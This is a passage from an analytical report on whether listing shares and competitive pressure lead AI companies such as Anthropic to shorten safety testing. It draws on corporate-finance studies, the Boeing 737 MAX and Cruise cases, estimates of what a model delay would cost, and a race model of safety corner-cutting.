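Stein's model predicts that managers will cut investment when they are about to sell shares. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) tests this using the dates when chief executives' shares and options vest, which is when the executives first become free to sell or exercise them. Comparing executives who sell with those who don't would not be a fair test, because an executive with private bad news about the business might sell shares and cut investment for the same reason. Grants made several years earlier largely determine vesting dates, so the dates are unlikely to depend on how business looks that quarter. Executives tend to sell more when more of their holdings vest.

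The study covered 26,724 quarters at listed American companies, using pay data for 2006 to 2010. When the value of vesting shares and options was one standard deviation higher, growth in research and capital spending was lower by an annualized 0.2% of the company's assets. That is 11% of the average investment rate, or about $1.8 million a year at a company with the median assets of $856 million. In quarters when more shares and options vested, companies were also more likely to tell investors to expect good earnings, and chief executives concentrated their share sales shortly after these announcements.

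These findings don't prove that the cuts did damage, because if chief executives usually spend too much, watching the share price might lead them to cut waste. Edmans and colleagues looked for other signs of greater efficiency, such as lower operating costs relative to sales, and found none, which counts somewhat against this reading. They also repeated the analysis with only the grants made at least two years earlier, in case boards had timed vesting to match a lull in good projects, and the result held. Still, Edmans (2019) accepted in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* that even with clear proof that incentives cause an action, it would be difficult to show that the action erodes long-term value.

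Anthropic's lock-up resembles these vesting schedules because the company set its terms before trading began. A researcher could in principle check whether release decisions cluster before the dates when insiders may sell, but one company offers only a few such dates. The amounts are also far outside the range of the study. The average chief executive in the sample had $785,000 vesting in a quarter, while each Anthropic founder filed to sell about $280 million. The effect might grow with the amount of money, or very rich founders might care less about the next few million.

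### Bernstein's comparison of completed and withdrawn IPOs

The quality of companies' patents falls after they go public. But Bernstein (2017), in *Innovator's Dilemma*, showed that the fall begins two years before the IPO, so listing can't be the whole cause. Companies may list soon after a breakthrough, when investors will pay the most, and their patents may later return to their usual quality.

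Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that completed an IPO with companies that filed for one and then withdrew. Both groups had wanted to list at a similar stage of life, but companies with poor prospects might be more likely to withdraw. Bernstein needed something that made some companies withdraw but had no other effect on their research, so he used the movement of the NASDAQ share index in the two months after each filing. A falling market discourages some companies from listing, but two bad months probably wouldn't change the quality of a company's inventions over the next five years.

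*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein 2011), an earlier draft of the paper, names three kinds of company that help explain the method. Sure Things list whatever the market does, Sensitive firms list only if the market rises, and Long Shots always withdraw. As an invented example, suppose that research would score 160 at Sure Things, 130 at Sensitive firms and 100 at Long Shots if they stayed private, and that listing lowers any company's score by 40.

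| | Market rises | Market falls |
|---|---|---|
| Sure Thing | Lists: 120 | Lists: 120 |
| Sensitive | Lists: 90 | Withdraws: 130 |
| Long Shot | Withdraws: 100 | Withdraws: 100 |

If rises and falls are equally likely and each kind of company is equally common, the companies that list and those that withdraw both have an average score of 110. A researcher who compared only the two groups would conclude that listing has no effect. The comparison hides the harm because the better companies listed.

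Comparing the columns avoids the mistake. The average score is 103.3 when the market rises and 116.7 when it falls, a difference of −13.3. Only a third of the companies changed their decision because of the market, so they must account for the whole difference. Dividing −13.3 by one-third gives −40, the true effect. In symbols, if *c* is the effect of listing and q_H and q_L are the scores of Sure Things and Long Shots before that effect, the simple comparison gives c + ⅔(q_H − q_L), while the column comparison gives (c/3) ÷ (1/3) = *c*.

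Real companies don't come in three kinds, so Bernstein used regressions. The equation of interest is

Yᵢ(after) = α + β·IPOᵢ + γ·Yᵢ(before) + δ·Xᵢ + νₖ + μₜ + εᵢ

Y is company *i*'s average innovation score in the five years after filing, or the three years before it. IPOᵢ is 1 if the company listed and 0 if it withdrew, so β is the effect of listing. Xᵢ holds other characteristics of the company, νₖ and μₜ account for differences between industries and filing years, and εᵢ is the variation the other terms don't explain. Bernstein first used a regression to predict IPOᵢ from the two-month NASDAQ return and the same controls, then put that prediction into the equation in place of the company's actual decision, so that β reflects only differences in listing that came from the market.

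The draft used filings to go public from 1985 to 2003 by companies with at least one successful patent application. Of these companies, 1,488 went public and 323 withdrew. On average, the NASDAQ rose 3% in the two months after filings by companies that listed and fell 6% after filings by those that withdrew. Bernstein scored each patent by how often later patents cited it, relative to other patents from the same year and technical field.

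In the published paper, going public reduced this measure of novelty by 40% but did not change the number of patents. Companies seem to have kept inventing at the same rate but on more conventional projects. The estimate in the draft was 50%, so the exact size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

The method fails if two months of share prices affect later research in some other way, for example by indicating which technologies are about to boom. Bernstein's scoring partly addresses this, because a boom in optical communications would raise citations for all patents in that field. He also checked NASDAQ returns from a period after the companies had decided whether to list. Those returns didn't predict the quality of later research, which is what one would expect if the market affected research only by changing which companies listed.

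Some of the decline came from people leaving. Bernstein found that inventors were about 18% more likely to leave a company that went public, and that many of them started new ventures. Those who stayed produced patents 48% lower in quality. Listed companies hired new inventors and bought other companies, and purchased patents made up almost a third of their portfolios within five years. A newly listed AI company could lose its most experienced safety researchers and use its shares to hire others or buy a safety start-up. Whether the company ended up better or worse off would depend on how much of the work relied on the departing researchers' knowledge.

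In the draft, the decline was also smaller where the chief executive chaired the board and was therefore harder to remove. Managers who feared for their jobs may have chosen projects they could easily explain to investors. If so, Anthropic's founders, with just over half of the votes on ordinary matters, should feel less of this pressure than most managers of newly listed companies. But Bernstein couldn't rule out that inventors had less to gain from a breakthrough once they had to share the profit with many other shareholders, or that new money let companies shift from inventing to selling. Later research on IPO attempts in several countries found that profits and sales per employee rise after listing, which fits a shift toward selling.

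The result applies to companies that a bad market would have deterred from listing. It doesn't estimate the effect on companies that would have listed anyway, which may include one as sought after as Anthropic. The result may also depend on the period, since 95 of the 323 withdrawals came in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst. Patents also don't measure safety directly. A company that moves to more conventional projects might give up speculative safety research, but it might also give up its riskiest products.

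### Comparing listed companies with private ones

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industry. The listed companies invested substantially less and responded less when opportunities improved. These differences were largest in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news, which is hard to explain unless the stock market plays some part. Still, companies of the same size and industry can differ in ways the data don't record, and those that stayed private may have had different plans from the start. But other research found that newly listed companies' capital spending and total assets grew by more than 40% over four years relative to similar private companies.

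Shive and Forster (2020), in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms*, compared the greenhouse gas emissions of listed and private companies between 2007 and 2016. Independent private companies polluted less than listed ones and were less likely to incur penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency. Private companies backed by investment firms did no better than listed companies. Unlisted frontier AI developers generally have large outside investors, so they may have more in common with these investor-backed companies than with independent ones. Because the study matched companies by observable characteristics, it can't show that the same company would pollute more after an IPO.

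Buyouts let researchers compare the same workplaces before and after a change of ownership. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) found that injury rates fell after private equity firms, which buy companies in order to sell them later, took listed American companies private. Leaving the stock market may not be the cause, because the buyers don't choose companies at random and often replace managers as well as shareholders. The fall is still surprising, because buyers also tend to add a lot of debt to the companies they buy, and two of the same researchers had earlier linked higher debt to more injuries. UCLA Anderson Review offered two explanations: the company no longer has to meet analysts' forecasts, and owners who plan to sell it in an IPO want a clean safety record to show investors. If the second explanation is right, an approaching IPO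 can make a workplace safer.

Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, linked stock market listing itself to fewer workplace injuries and pointed to the greater scrutiny that listed companies attract. This is hard to reconcile fully with the buyout evidence, but the companies are different. A young business entering the stock market may be setting up proper safety procedures for the first time, while a mature one leaving it may have spent years cutting costs to meet forecasts. Anthropic is closer in age to the young business, but it already had detailed safety policies when it listed, so it had less to gain from formalizing its procedures.

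### The case that short-termism is overstated

Mark Roe, a professor at Harvard Law School, set out the opposing view in his 2022 book *Missing the Target*. He didn't deny that some managers cut good projects to please the market, but he doubted that the cuts have much effect on the economy as a whole. If stock markets were severely reducing long-term investment, he argued, research spending in the United States should have fallen, but it has risen. Investors have also paid very high prices for technology companies whose profits lay far in the future. And when a listed company passes up a good project, a private company or a start-up can take it on.

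This last argument is much weaker for safety work. If one AI company drops a promising product, a rival may build it and customers lose little. But rivals can't make up for a test the company skips on its own model, because outsiders seldom have the access they would need. Total research spending across the economy could therefore look healthy while some companies released models with too little testing.

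Roe's stronger argument against blaming the stock market is that much of what people call short-termism is really companies leaving others to bear the harm they cause. An AI company would be doing this if its models harmed people who couldn't recover their losses. Having more patient shareholders or staying private wouldn't change that company's incentives.

Several of the studies support him in part. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, private companies were as willing as listed ones to cut spending, and private companies with professional investors polluted as much as listed ones. The injury research is harder to explain as selfishness by companies with long horizons, because it covered only listed companies and the differences appeared around an earnings forecast.

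### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in August 2011, eight months after its rival Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of the A320. Updating an existing aircraft was quicker than designing a new one. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each plane repeatedly activated MCAS. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

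In September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that competition with Airbus had put Boeing under great financial pressure, and that efforts to cut costs and keep the 737 MAX on schedule had undermined safety. Company records showed plans to remove thousands of hours of testing and simulator work from the program. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. That gave the company a reason to play down how much MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, differed from what pilots already knew. In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about the software.

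Indonesian investigators listed nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash, including the reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, and mistakes in maintaining the aircraft. Cost pressure at Boeing can explain only some of these.

The inquiries establish that managers were under pressure and took shortcuts. It is less clear how much of the pressure came from shareholders, since a private manufacturer would also have feared losing airlines to Airbus. Boeing spent about $43 billion buying back shares between 2013 and 2019, so it could have afforded more testing, but it may still have been unwilling to take the time.

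Boeing's shares closed at a record high on 1 March 2019, four months after the first 737 MAX crash and nine days before the second. Investors knew that a new aircraft had crashed and could read that regulators were looking into MCAS, its flight-control software, yet they did not mark the shares down for a problem that later cost Boeing around $20 billion. If investors could misjudge the danger that badly after a crash, managers had little reason to expect them to reward extra testing before one.

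### Cruise's robotaxis

The self-driving car company Cruise never listed its own shares, but its majority owner, General Motors (GM), was listed and had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. In 2023 Cruise was losing GM well over $1 billion a year and preparing to expand to several more American cities. That August, California allowed it to run a paid service in San Francisco at all hours.

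On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November.

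The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to investigate, published a report in January 2024 that focused on what the company had told regulators and journalists after the crash. In meetings with officials, employees had played a video of the accident without mentioning the dragging, which some officials may not have seen because of poor internet connections. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, errors of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that employees had set out to deceive regulators in those meetings. Later that year, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash.

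The Cruise case is better evidence about candor than about the effect of growth on safety. Cruise had a strong commercial reason to keep its permits, and its managers left out the fact most likely to make it lose them. The case is often described as growth at the expense of safety, which has some truth to it, because Cruise was expanding fast while its cars were already blocking streets and fire engines. But the outside report did not establish that growth targets caused the software's mistake, and another driver caused the first collision. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

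Cruise also shows that a parent company's listing can affect an unlisted subsidiary, because its parent, GM, had made public promises about Cruise's growth. The same could happen at an AI laboratory inside a larger listed company, such as xAI within SpaceX.

### What carries over to AI

The findings about how managers behave near an earnings target are the most likely to apply to AI companies. A finance chief can postpone a safety test as easily as an advertising campaign, and outsiders are probably less likely to notice. Caskey and Ozel's results on insurance and government contracts may also apply. Some AI companies sell to governments, and a customer that refused to buy a poorly tested model would give managers an immediate reason to test it.

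A 12% rise in injuries at warehouses and factories can't be converted into a number of skipped tests or a greater chance of disaster at an AI company. Injured employees can also complain, join a union or ask for higher pay, so their employer bears some of the consequences. The people whom a dangerous AI model might harm mostly don't work for its developer, so in that respect pollution is a closer comparison than workplace accidents.

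The largest difference between these studies and AI is how many events researchers can count. Caskey and Ozel could detect a modest difference of 12% because injuries are common, at about four a year for every 100 workers. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the same difference in disasters between two equally large groups of AI releases, one rushed and one not, would take about 2,400 disasters. Even if rushing doubled the risk, it would take about 70.

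A clean record doesn't offer much reassurance either. If a company released 20 models without a disaster, and each release carried the same independent risk, the record would rule out only risks above roughly 14% per release, with 95% confidence. Almost no one would accept a 1% risk of disaster per release, yet a company taking that risk would have about a four in five chance of completing 20 releases without one.

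Researchers could instead measure shortcuts by counting the tests that a company planned and then dropped, or the days testers had with the final version of a model. Shortcuts are frequent enough to compare across quarters and between companies, but the figures are usually private. The number of testing hours Boeing had planned to cut became public after both aircraft had crashed, when a congressional committee obtained the company's records.

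## What it costs an AI company to delay a model

AI companies rarely reveal which tests they planned and then dropped, but Anthropic's IPO papers contain enough figures to estimate roughly what delaying a model for a test would cost. The company earns most of its money from models that are only months old. It has promised suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power and must pay much of that whether or not it has a new model to sell.

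### How fast a model ages

The technology writer Azhar noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (2026) that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models six months old or less. Six months without a release would not lose the company that share of its sales, because most customers would go on paying for the model they already have. The share can be high simply because customers switch to new models quickly. If Anthropic replaced its main model every three months and every customer switched on the first day, all its revenue would come from models less than three months old, even if no customer spent more because of the upgrade. A delay loses the company the growth the new model would have brought, and any customers who leave for something better.

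The third quarter of 2026 gives some idea of the size of that loss. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's models had been weaker than OpenAI's for a time. Anthropic's revenue grew by $5.4 billion that quarter, after growing by $6.8 billion in the second, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). If it had grown by as much as in the second quarter, it would have been $1.4 billion, or about 8%, higher. Price cuts on new model versions and contract discounts also slowed growth, reducing the increase by about $600 million, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

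A delay would cost more if every later model slipped too. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter. If all of that growth depended on new models and the whole release schedule moved back two months, revenue on any given date would be about 23% lower than it would have been without the delay. This is probably near the upper limit of the loss, because some growth comes from selling existing models to new customers, and researchers can keep working on the next model while testers examine the current one.

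PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) estimated that a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, has a half-life of six to 12 months. By that estimate, a company that delays a finished model by two months loses between 11% and 21% of the model's lead before release. PitchBook expected customers to switch providers more slowly than benchmark rankings change, because many have built Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into the systems they use to check and release software.

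Most of Anthropic's customers are free to leave at any time, though. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasted this with the company's fixed bills. In the first nine months of 2026, 79% of its revenue came from services that customers pay for as they use them, so a customer who prefers a rival's model can shift work to it.

### Computing bills that continue during a delay

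Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). On that schedule, managers ordered the capacity for December 2026 in the second half of 2025, long before testers could say whether the models that would run on it were safe to release. The company's purchase commitments, excluding leases, grew from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion by the third quarter of 2026.

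The amended prospectus of 2 November gives the total with leases included. EconoTimes reported these figures:

| Anthropic's commitments, almost all for computing | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Total purchases and leases | 895.4 |
| Due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 | 69.8 |
| Due through 2030 | 447.5 |
| Part of the total that has conditions attached or that a party can end | 213.8 |
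| Likely payments without a fixed amount, outside the total | 150 to 175 |

The $69.8 billion due within a year is slightly more than Anthropic would take in if its revenue stayed at the third-quarter level for four quarters. Some of the contracts are take-or-pay, which means the company pays for capacity even if it doesn't use it. Avoiding the $213.8 billion that is conditional or open to termination would hardly help a company that wanted to delay a model this winter, because, as Cape Fear Advisors pointed out, only $4.3 billion of it falls due by September 2027.

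The agreements with SpaceX, whose xAI business competes with Anthropic, are shorter. Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which was expected in December. The total could reach $120.5 billion by 2029. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), neither side can cancel before initial periods end in January and March 2027, and after that each must give 90 days' notice to cancel. If Anthropic decided in December to hold a model back for three months, it would still owe SpaceX about $9.3 billion for those months.

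The company would owe the same $9.3 billion if it released the model on time, so the bill is not itself a cost of delay. But fixed bills make delay expensive because the company can't cut its computing costs when sales fall short. They also create a kind of deadline, since the managers who ordered the capacity were counting on a certain level of sales to pay for it.

The computing capacity meant for a delayed model need not sit idle, either. Rijo reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) that demand in the third quarter was so strong that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice. Anthropic told investors that this power "currently costs significantly more" than its long-term supply. During a shortage like that, a company can use the delayed model's chips to serve existing customers or run more safety tests, and it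 can buy less computing power at the higher price. A delay costs the company more when demand is weak and much of its data center capacity is already unused.

Anthropic has tried to keep some flexibility through an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, in which it secures data center space early but waits to order the chips until it knows better how many it needs. The more it buys this way, the less a late model should cost.

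OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus, so outsiders can't separate its firm commitments from its plans. In November 2025, Altman put the total at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, cited a report that OpenAI took in roughly $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 with an operating margin of about −122%, which implies an operating loss of nearly $7 billion. A private company losing money at that rate may find a delay harder to afford than a listed one with more cash.

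### Investors' money that depends on milestones

In April 2026, Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more if the company reached certain commercial milestones, according to Smalera. If those milestones depend on sales, delaying a model could postpone the additional investment as well as the revenue from the model.

Amazon would receive a stake in Anthropic in return for its $20 billion, so a missed milestone would cost Anthropic only the difference between Amazon's terms and the terms it could get elsewhere. That difference could be painful for a private company short of cash, but it is probably minor for Anthropic now, because the company has just raised four times as much from the public as Amazon would invest.

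Amazon has a larger conditional deal with OpenAI. In February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion, $15 billion at the start and the other $35 billion once OpenAI met certain conditions. An IPO was reportedly one way to meet them. If that still applies, Altman's decision to put off OpenAI's listing, partly on safety grounds, may be delaying the $35 billion. Funding that depends on an IPO gives managers a reason to list sooner and, before that, to show the growth that new shareholders will want.

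### When a delay pays for shareholders

Suppose that delaying a model costs Anthropic 10% of one quarter's revenue and lowers the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point, say from 3% to 2%. Both numbers are assumptions. Ten percent of third-quarter revenue is about $1.7 billion. If Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of an accident and *L* is what the accident would cost the company, the delay pays for shareholders when

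Δ*p* × *L* > $1.7 billion

If Δ*p* is 0.01, *L* must be more than $170 billion, nearly a tenth of Anthropic's $1.75 trillion market value after its first day of trading.

The 737 MAX cost Boeing around $20 billion. For an accident of that size, the delay would have to lower the risk by 8.5 percentage points to break even. But Boeing was a much smaller company than Anthropic, worth about $250 billion at its peak in 2019, so the cost was about 8% of its value. The same share of Anthropic's value would be $140 billion, which is not far below the break-even figure.

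The assumed one-point reduction in accident risk also depends on what the extra tests can achieve. There might be a one in five chance that odd results point to a real fault, and an even chance that two more months of testing would find it. If an undiscovered fault had a 10% chance of causing an accident, the delay would reduce the risk by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1, or one percentage point, provided that the company fixed what it found. Without warning signs to investigate, the expected reduction would usually be much smaller.

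The table shows how costly an accident would have to be, in billions of dollars, for the delay to pay under other assumptions.

| Share of a quarter's revenue lost | Risk falls by 0.1 points | Risk falls by 1 point | Risk falls by 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 850 | 85 | 17 |
| 10% | 1,700 | 170 | 34 |
| 25% | 4,200 | 420 | 85 |

Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so a delay that would need to prevent a $4.2 trillion loss, as in the bottom row, can't be justified on financial grounds alone. The $1.7 trillion in the row above is slightly less than Anthropic's market value, so an accident would have to destroy almost the whole company to justify giving up 10% of a quarter's revenue to make it a tenth of a percentage point less likely.

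All these thresholds are higher because computing bills are fixed and don't fall when sales do. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter. If Anthropic could save that amount on each dollar of lost sales, the delay would cost about $0.7 billion instead of $1.7 billion, and the break-even loss would fall from $170 billion to about $71 billion. Even under flexible contracts, it would save less than this, because the 58 cents cover research and training as well as serving customers.

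A delay is harder to justify for managers who watch the share price. If investors took the 10% revenue shortfall as permanent, the company's value could fall by around $175 billion. A manager who expected that reaction and gave it full weight would delay only if doing so cut the risk of an accident by at least ten percentage points, even if the accident would wipe out the company. Explaining the delay convincingly could therefore save shareholders far more than the lost sales are worth.

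### Harm that the company does not pay for

The break-even calculation counts only the company's losses. If an accident cost Anthropic $50 billion in lost business and did $500 billion of harm to other people, and the company eventually paid a tenth of that harm in compensation, its own loss would be $100 billion, too little to justify the delay. The total harm would be $550 billion, because compensation shifts part of the victims' loss to the company without adding to it. Lowering the chance of that accident by one percentage point would be worth $5.5 billion to everyone together, about three times what the delay costs the company.

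A company might pay for so little of the harm done with its model for several reasons. Victims of a computer attack may never learn which model the attackers used. If they do, they still have to persuade a court that the developer, and not only the attackers, was at fault. And some losses, such as a general fall in trust or a weakened power grid, are spread over so many people that few would sue.

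A delay also has costs to society that don't appear in the company's accounts. Customers go without a better model that they might have used to find security holes or treat patients, and those benefits could be worth more than the price they would have paid. On the other hand, some of the $1.7 billion would go to other AI companies, so that part isn't a loss to society as a whole. Delays are more worthwhile than they look to shareholders once harm to outsiders is counted, but some still aren't worthwhile.

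Limited liability widens the gap for the worst accidents. Shareholders can lose the value of their shares, but victims can't make them pay the company's unpaid debts. For Anthropic's shareholders, an accident that did $20 trillion of damage would be no worse financially than one that did $2 trillion, because either could leave their shares worthless. A delay that removed a one-in-10,000 chance of the $20 trillion accident would be worth $2 billion to society, more than the $1.7 billion it cost, but at most $175 million to shareholders.

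In 1986, the economist Steven Shavell analyzed the judgment-proof problem, in which a company that can't pay for all the harm it might do has too little reason to prevent it. Anthropic's market value overstates what victims could collect, because most of it reflects expected future profits that a disaster could eliminate. If Anthropic went bankrupt, victims would also have to share what was left with other creditors, which could include suppliers with long-term computing contracts.

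Index funds and other owners with broad holdings would bear some of the wider damage through their other shares, but they would still have to persuade Anthropic's managers to give up revenue to protect those investments.

### Customers who buy on trust

About 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic in the year to 30 September, and together they supplied 74% of its revenue, according to the research company Sacra. The five largest supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Large businesses give the models access to their code and records, and they can afford to check a supplier's safety record before they buy. If an accident drove away the five largest customers, Anthropic would lose about $4.2 billion a quarter at its third-quarter rate of sales, two and a half times the assumed cost of the delay.

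That loss would still take ten years to reach $170 billion if the customers' spending stayed level. It would take much less time if their spending kept growing, and other customers would probably leave with them. But the dependence on Claude Code that PitchBook described would make it hard for some customers to switch, and those customers are more likely both to wait for a late model and to stay after an accident.

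Customers care most about failures that would hurt them, such as an AI agent deleting their files or leaking their data. They have much less reason to check whether a model could help a stranger build a weapon. A company that wants to keep its customers' trust therefore has a stronger motive to test for reliability and security than for dangers to the public.

Caution can attract customers as well as keep them. After Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release in April, *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) suggested that the decision "could pay off in the long run".

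### Cash to wait with

Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, Nolan reported. The company itself sold about 956 million of the IPO shares, raising roughly $79 billion before fees, and it raised another $26 billion in the private placement. The total is about $250 billion, less whatever it has spent since September. A $1.7 billion loss would be less than 1% of that.

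The IPO money doesn't change the break-even sum, because a delay loses the same amount however much cash the company has. But a company about to run out of cash might have to release a model to survive, even if its managers believed that waiting would be better for shareholders in the long run. With the IPO money, Anthropic is not in that position this winter.

Delays could strain Anthropic's finances in a few years. Ortutay (2026) noted in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* that the company will probably get through its cash quickly, given its spending plans, if it can't raise more. Its existing commitments average about $116 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030, compared with about $70 billion in the year to September 2027. The cash from the IPO can pay for a pause of a few months but couldn't make up for several years of slow growth, so managers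 may worry less about one delay than about setting a pattern of delays.

### Sharma's 90-day test

*Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) proposed that before a board approves a launch, it should ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay. Sharma, a US delegate to an international committee on AI standards, wanted the estimates to cover which computing bills would continue, what the company would still owe its customers, and what would happen to its cash, the forecasts it has given investors and employees' pay. The aim is to learn in advance whether using a safeguard would set off a financial crisis. Sharma described the 90 days as a stress test, not a standard length for every delay.

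A rough estimate for Anthropic might assume that a 90-day delay stopped growth completely. The company's revenue for the quarter would be about $17 billion, instead of the $25 billion it would reach at the third-quarter growth rate. It would also have to pay about $17 billion toward its computing commitments, or more if payments rise during the year. The $8 billion shortfall is about 3% of its cash, so the company could afford to wait. The effect on employees' pay would probably be harder to accept, because they hold so much stock.

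An obvious weakness of the test is that it measures only the cost of waiting. A board that saw an $8 billion shortfall next to a vague warning from the safety team might be more inclined to launch than before. The board would also need an estimate of the possible harm, including harm to people outside the company, even if that estimate were very uncertain. The finance chief's figure would be uncertain too, because nobody knows how many customers would leave.

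Running the test just before a launch may also be too late to change much. By then the company has ordered the computing power and perhaps promised customers a date. Sharma asked boards to set aside money for a pause, and the best time to do that is probably when they sign the computing contracts, a year or more earlier. They could then buy less capacity, pay extra for the right to postpone delivery, or budget for one of the next few models to be three months late.

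## How rivalry between AI companies shortens testing

How much a company loses by delaying a model depends largely on what its rivals do in the meantime. Anthropic would lose few customers by waiting two months if OpenAI and Google held back their next models for the same period, but it could lose many if they went ahead. Managers usually have to guess what rivals will do, and those who expect rivals to hurry have a reason to hurry too, even at a company with no outside shareholders.

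### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

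μ determines how much a team improves its chance of winning by dropping precautions. If μ is 10, teams' capabilities usually differ by several points, and a team gains only one point by dropping every precaution. If μ is 0.5, a team that drops every precaution will beat any rival that keeps them all.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between the teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, while at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

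Take two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's, and suppose both have chosen the same safety level *s*. Each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, at an expected cost of ε/2. Neither team wants to change its safety level when the gain equals the cost:

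se/μ = 1/2, so s = μ/(2e)

If the answer is above 1, both teams choose complete safety. If μ and *e* are both 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5, and the winner has an even chance of causing a disaster. Neither team gains from the risk, because each wins half the time, as it would if both were completely safe.

The calculation changes when the teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the stronger team leads by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The weaker team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then also roughly its payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as

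s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. When *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead runs a 50% risk of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.2, the risk rises to 80%.

### More teams, more hostility and more information

When *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, the safety level is μ/(*en*), so the winner is less safe when there are more teams or more hostility between them. The table shows the chance of disaster in a race where μ is 2, calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

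| Teams and hostility | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about capabilities increases the danger because teams can use it to decide when to cut precautions. A team that learns it is weak has little chance of winning unless it cuts them, and a leader that sees a rival close behind can't take many without risking its lead. However, extra teams can slightly reduce the risk when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut precautions. At μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five.

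Nobody knows μ or *e* for today's AI companies, so these percentages aren't forecasts. The model also has a single race with one winner, whereas AI companies release one system after another and several of them make money at once. The effect of a small lead applies best to real companies. A company whose system is clearly ahead can spend two months on tests and still be ahead afterwards.

### When being careful pays

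In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) allowed that a race between AI companies may have no end point, with each company continually trying to stay ahead of the others. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. They asked why drug companies, which also profit from reaching the market early, don't generally race to the bottom on safety. The answer they found most plausible was that regulators, courts and customers make selling an unsafe drug expensive for the company.

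They thought pressure from customers, regulators and courts to make products safe was weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and the developer may misjudge it too. Regulators had written few rules for AI, and they may lack the technical knowledge to write good ones. If progress comes in sudden jumps, a company might gain a huge advantage before customers or courts can react.

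In an invented example, the table shows one company's profit from a release, depending on what it and its rival do.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival cuts tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests fully | 100 | 40 |
| Company cuts tests | 110 | 60 |

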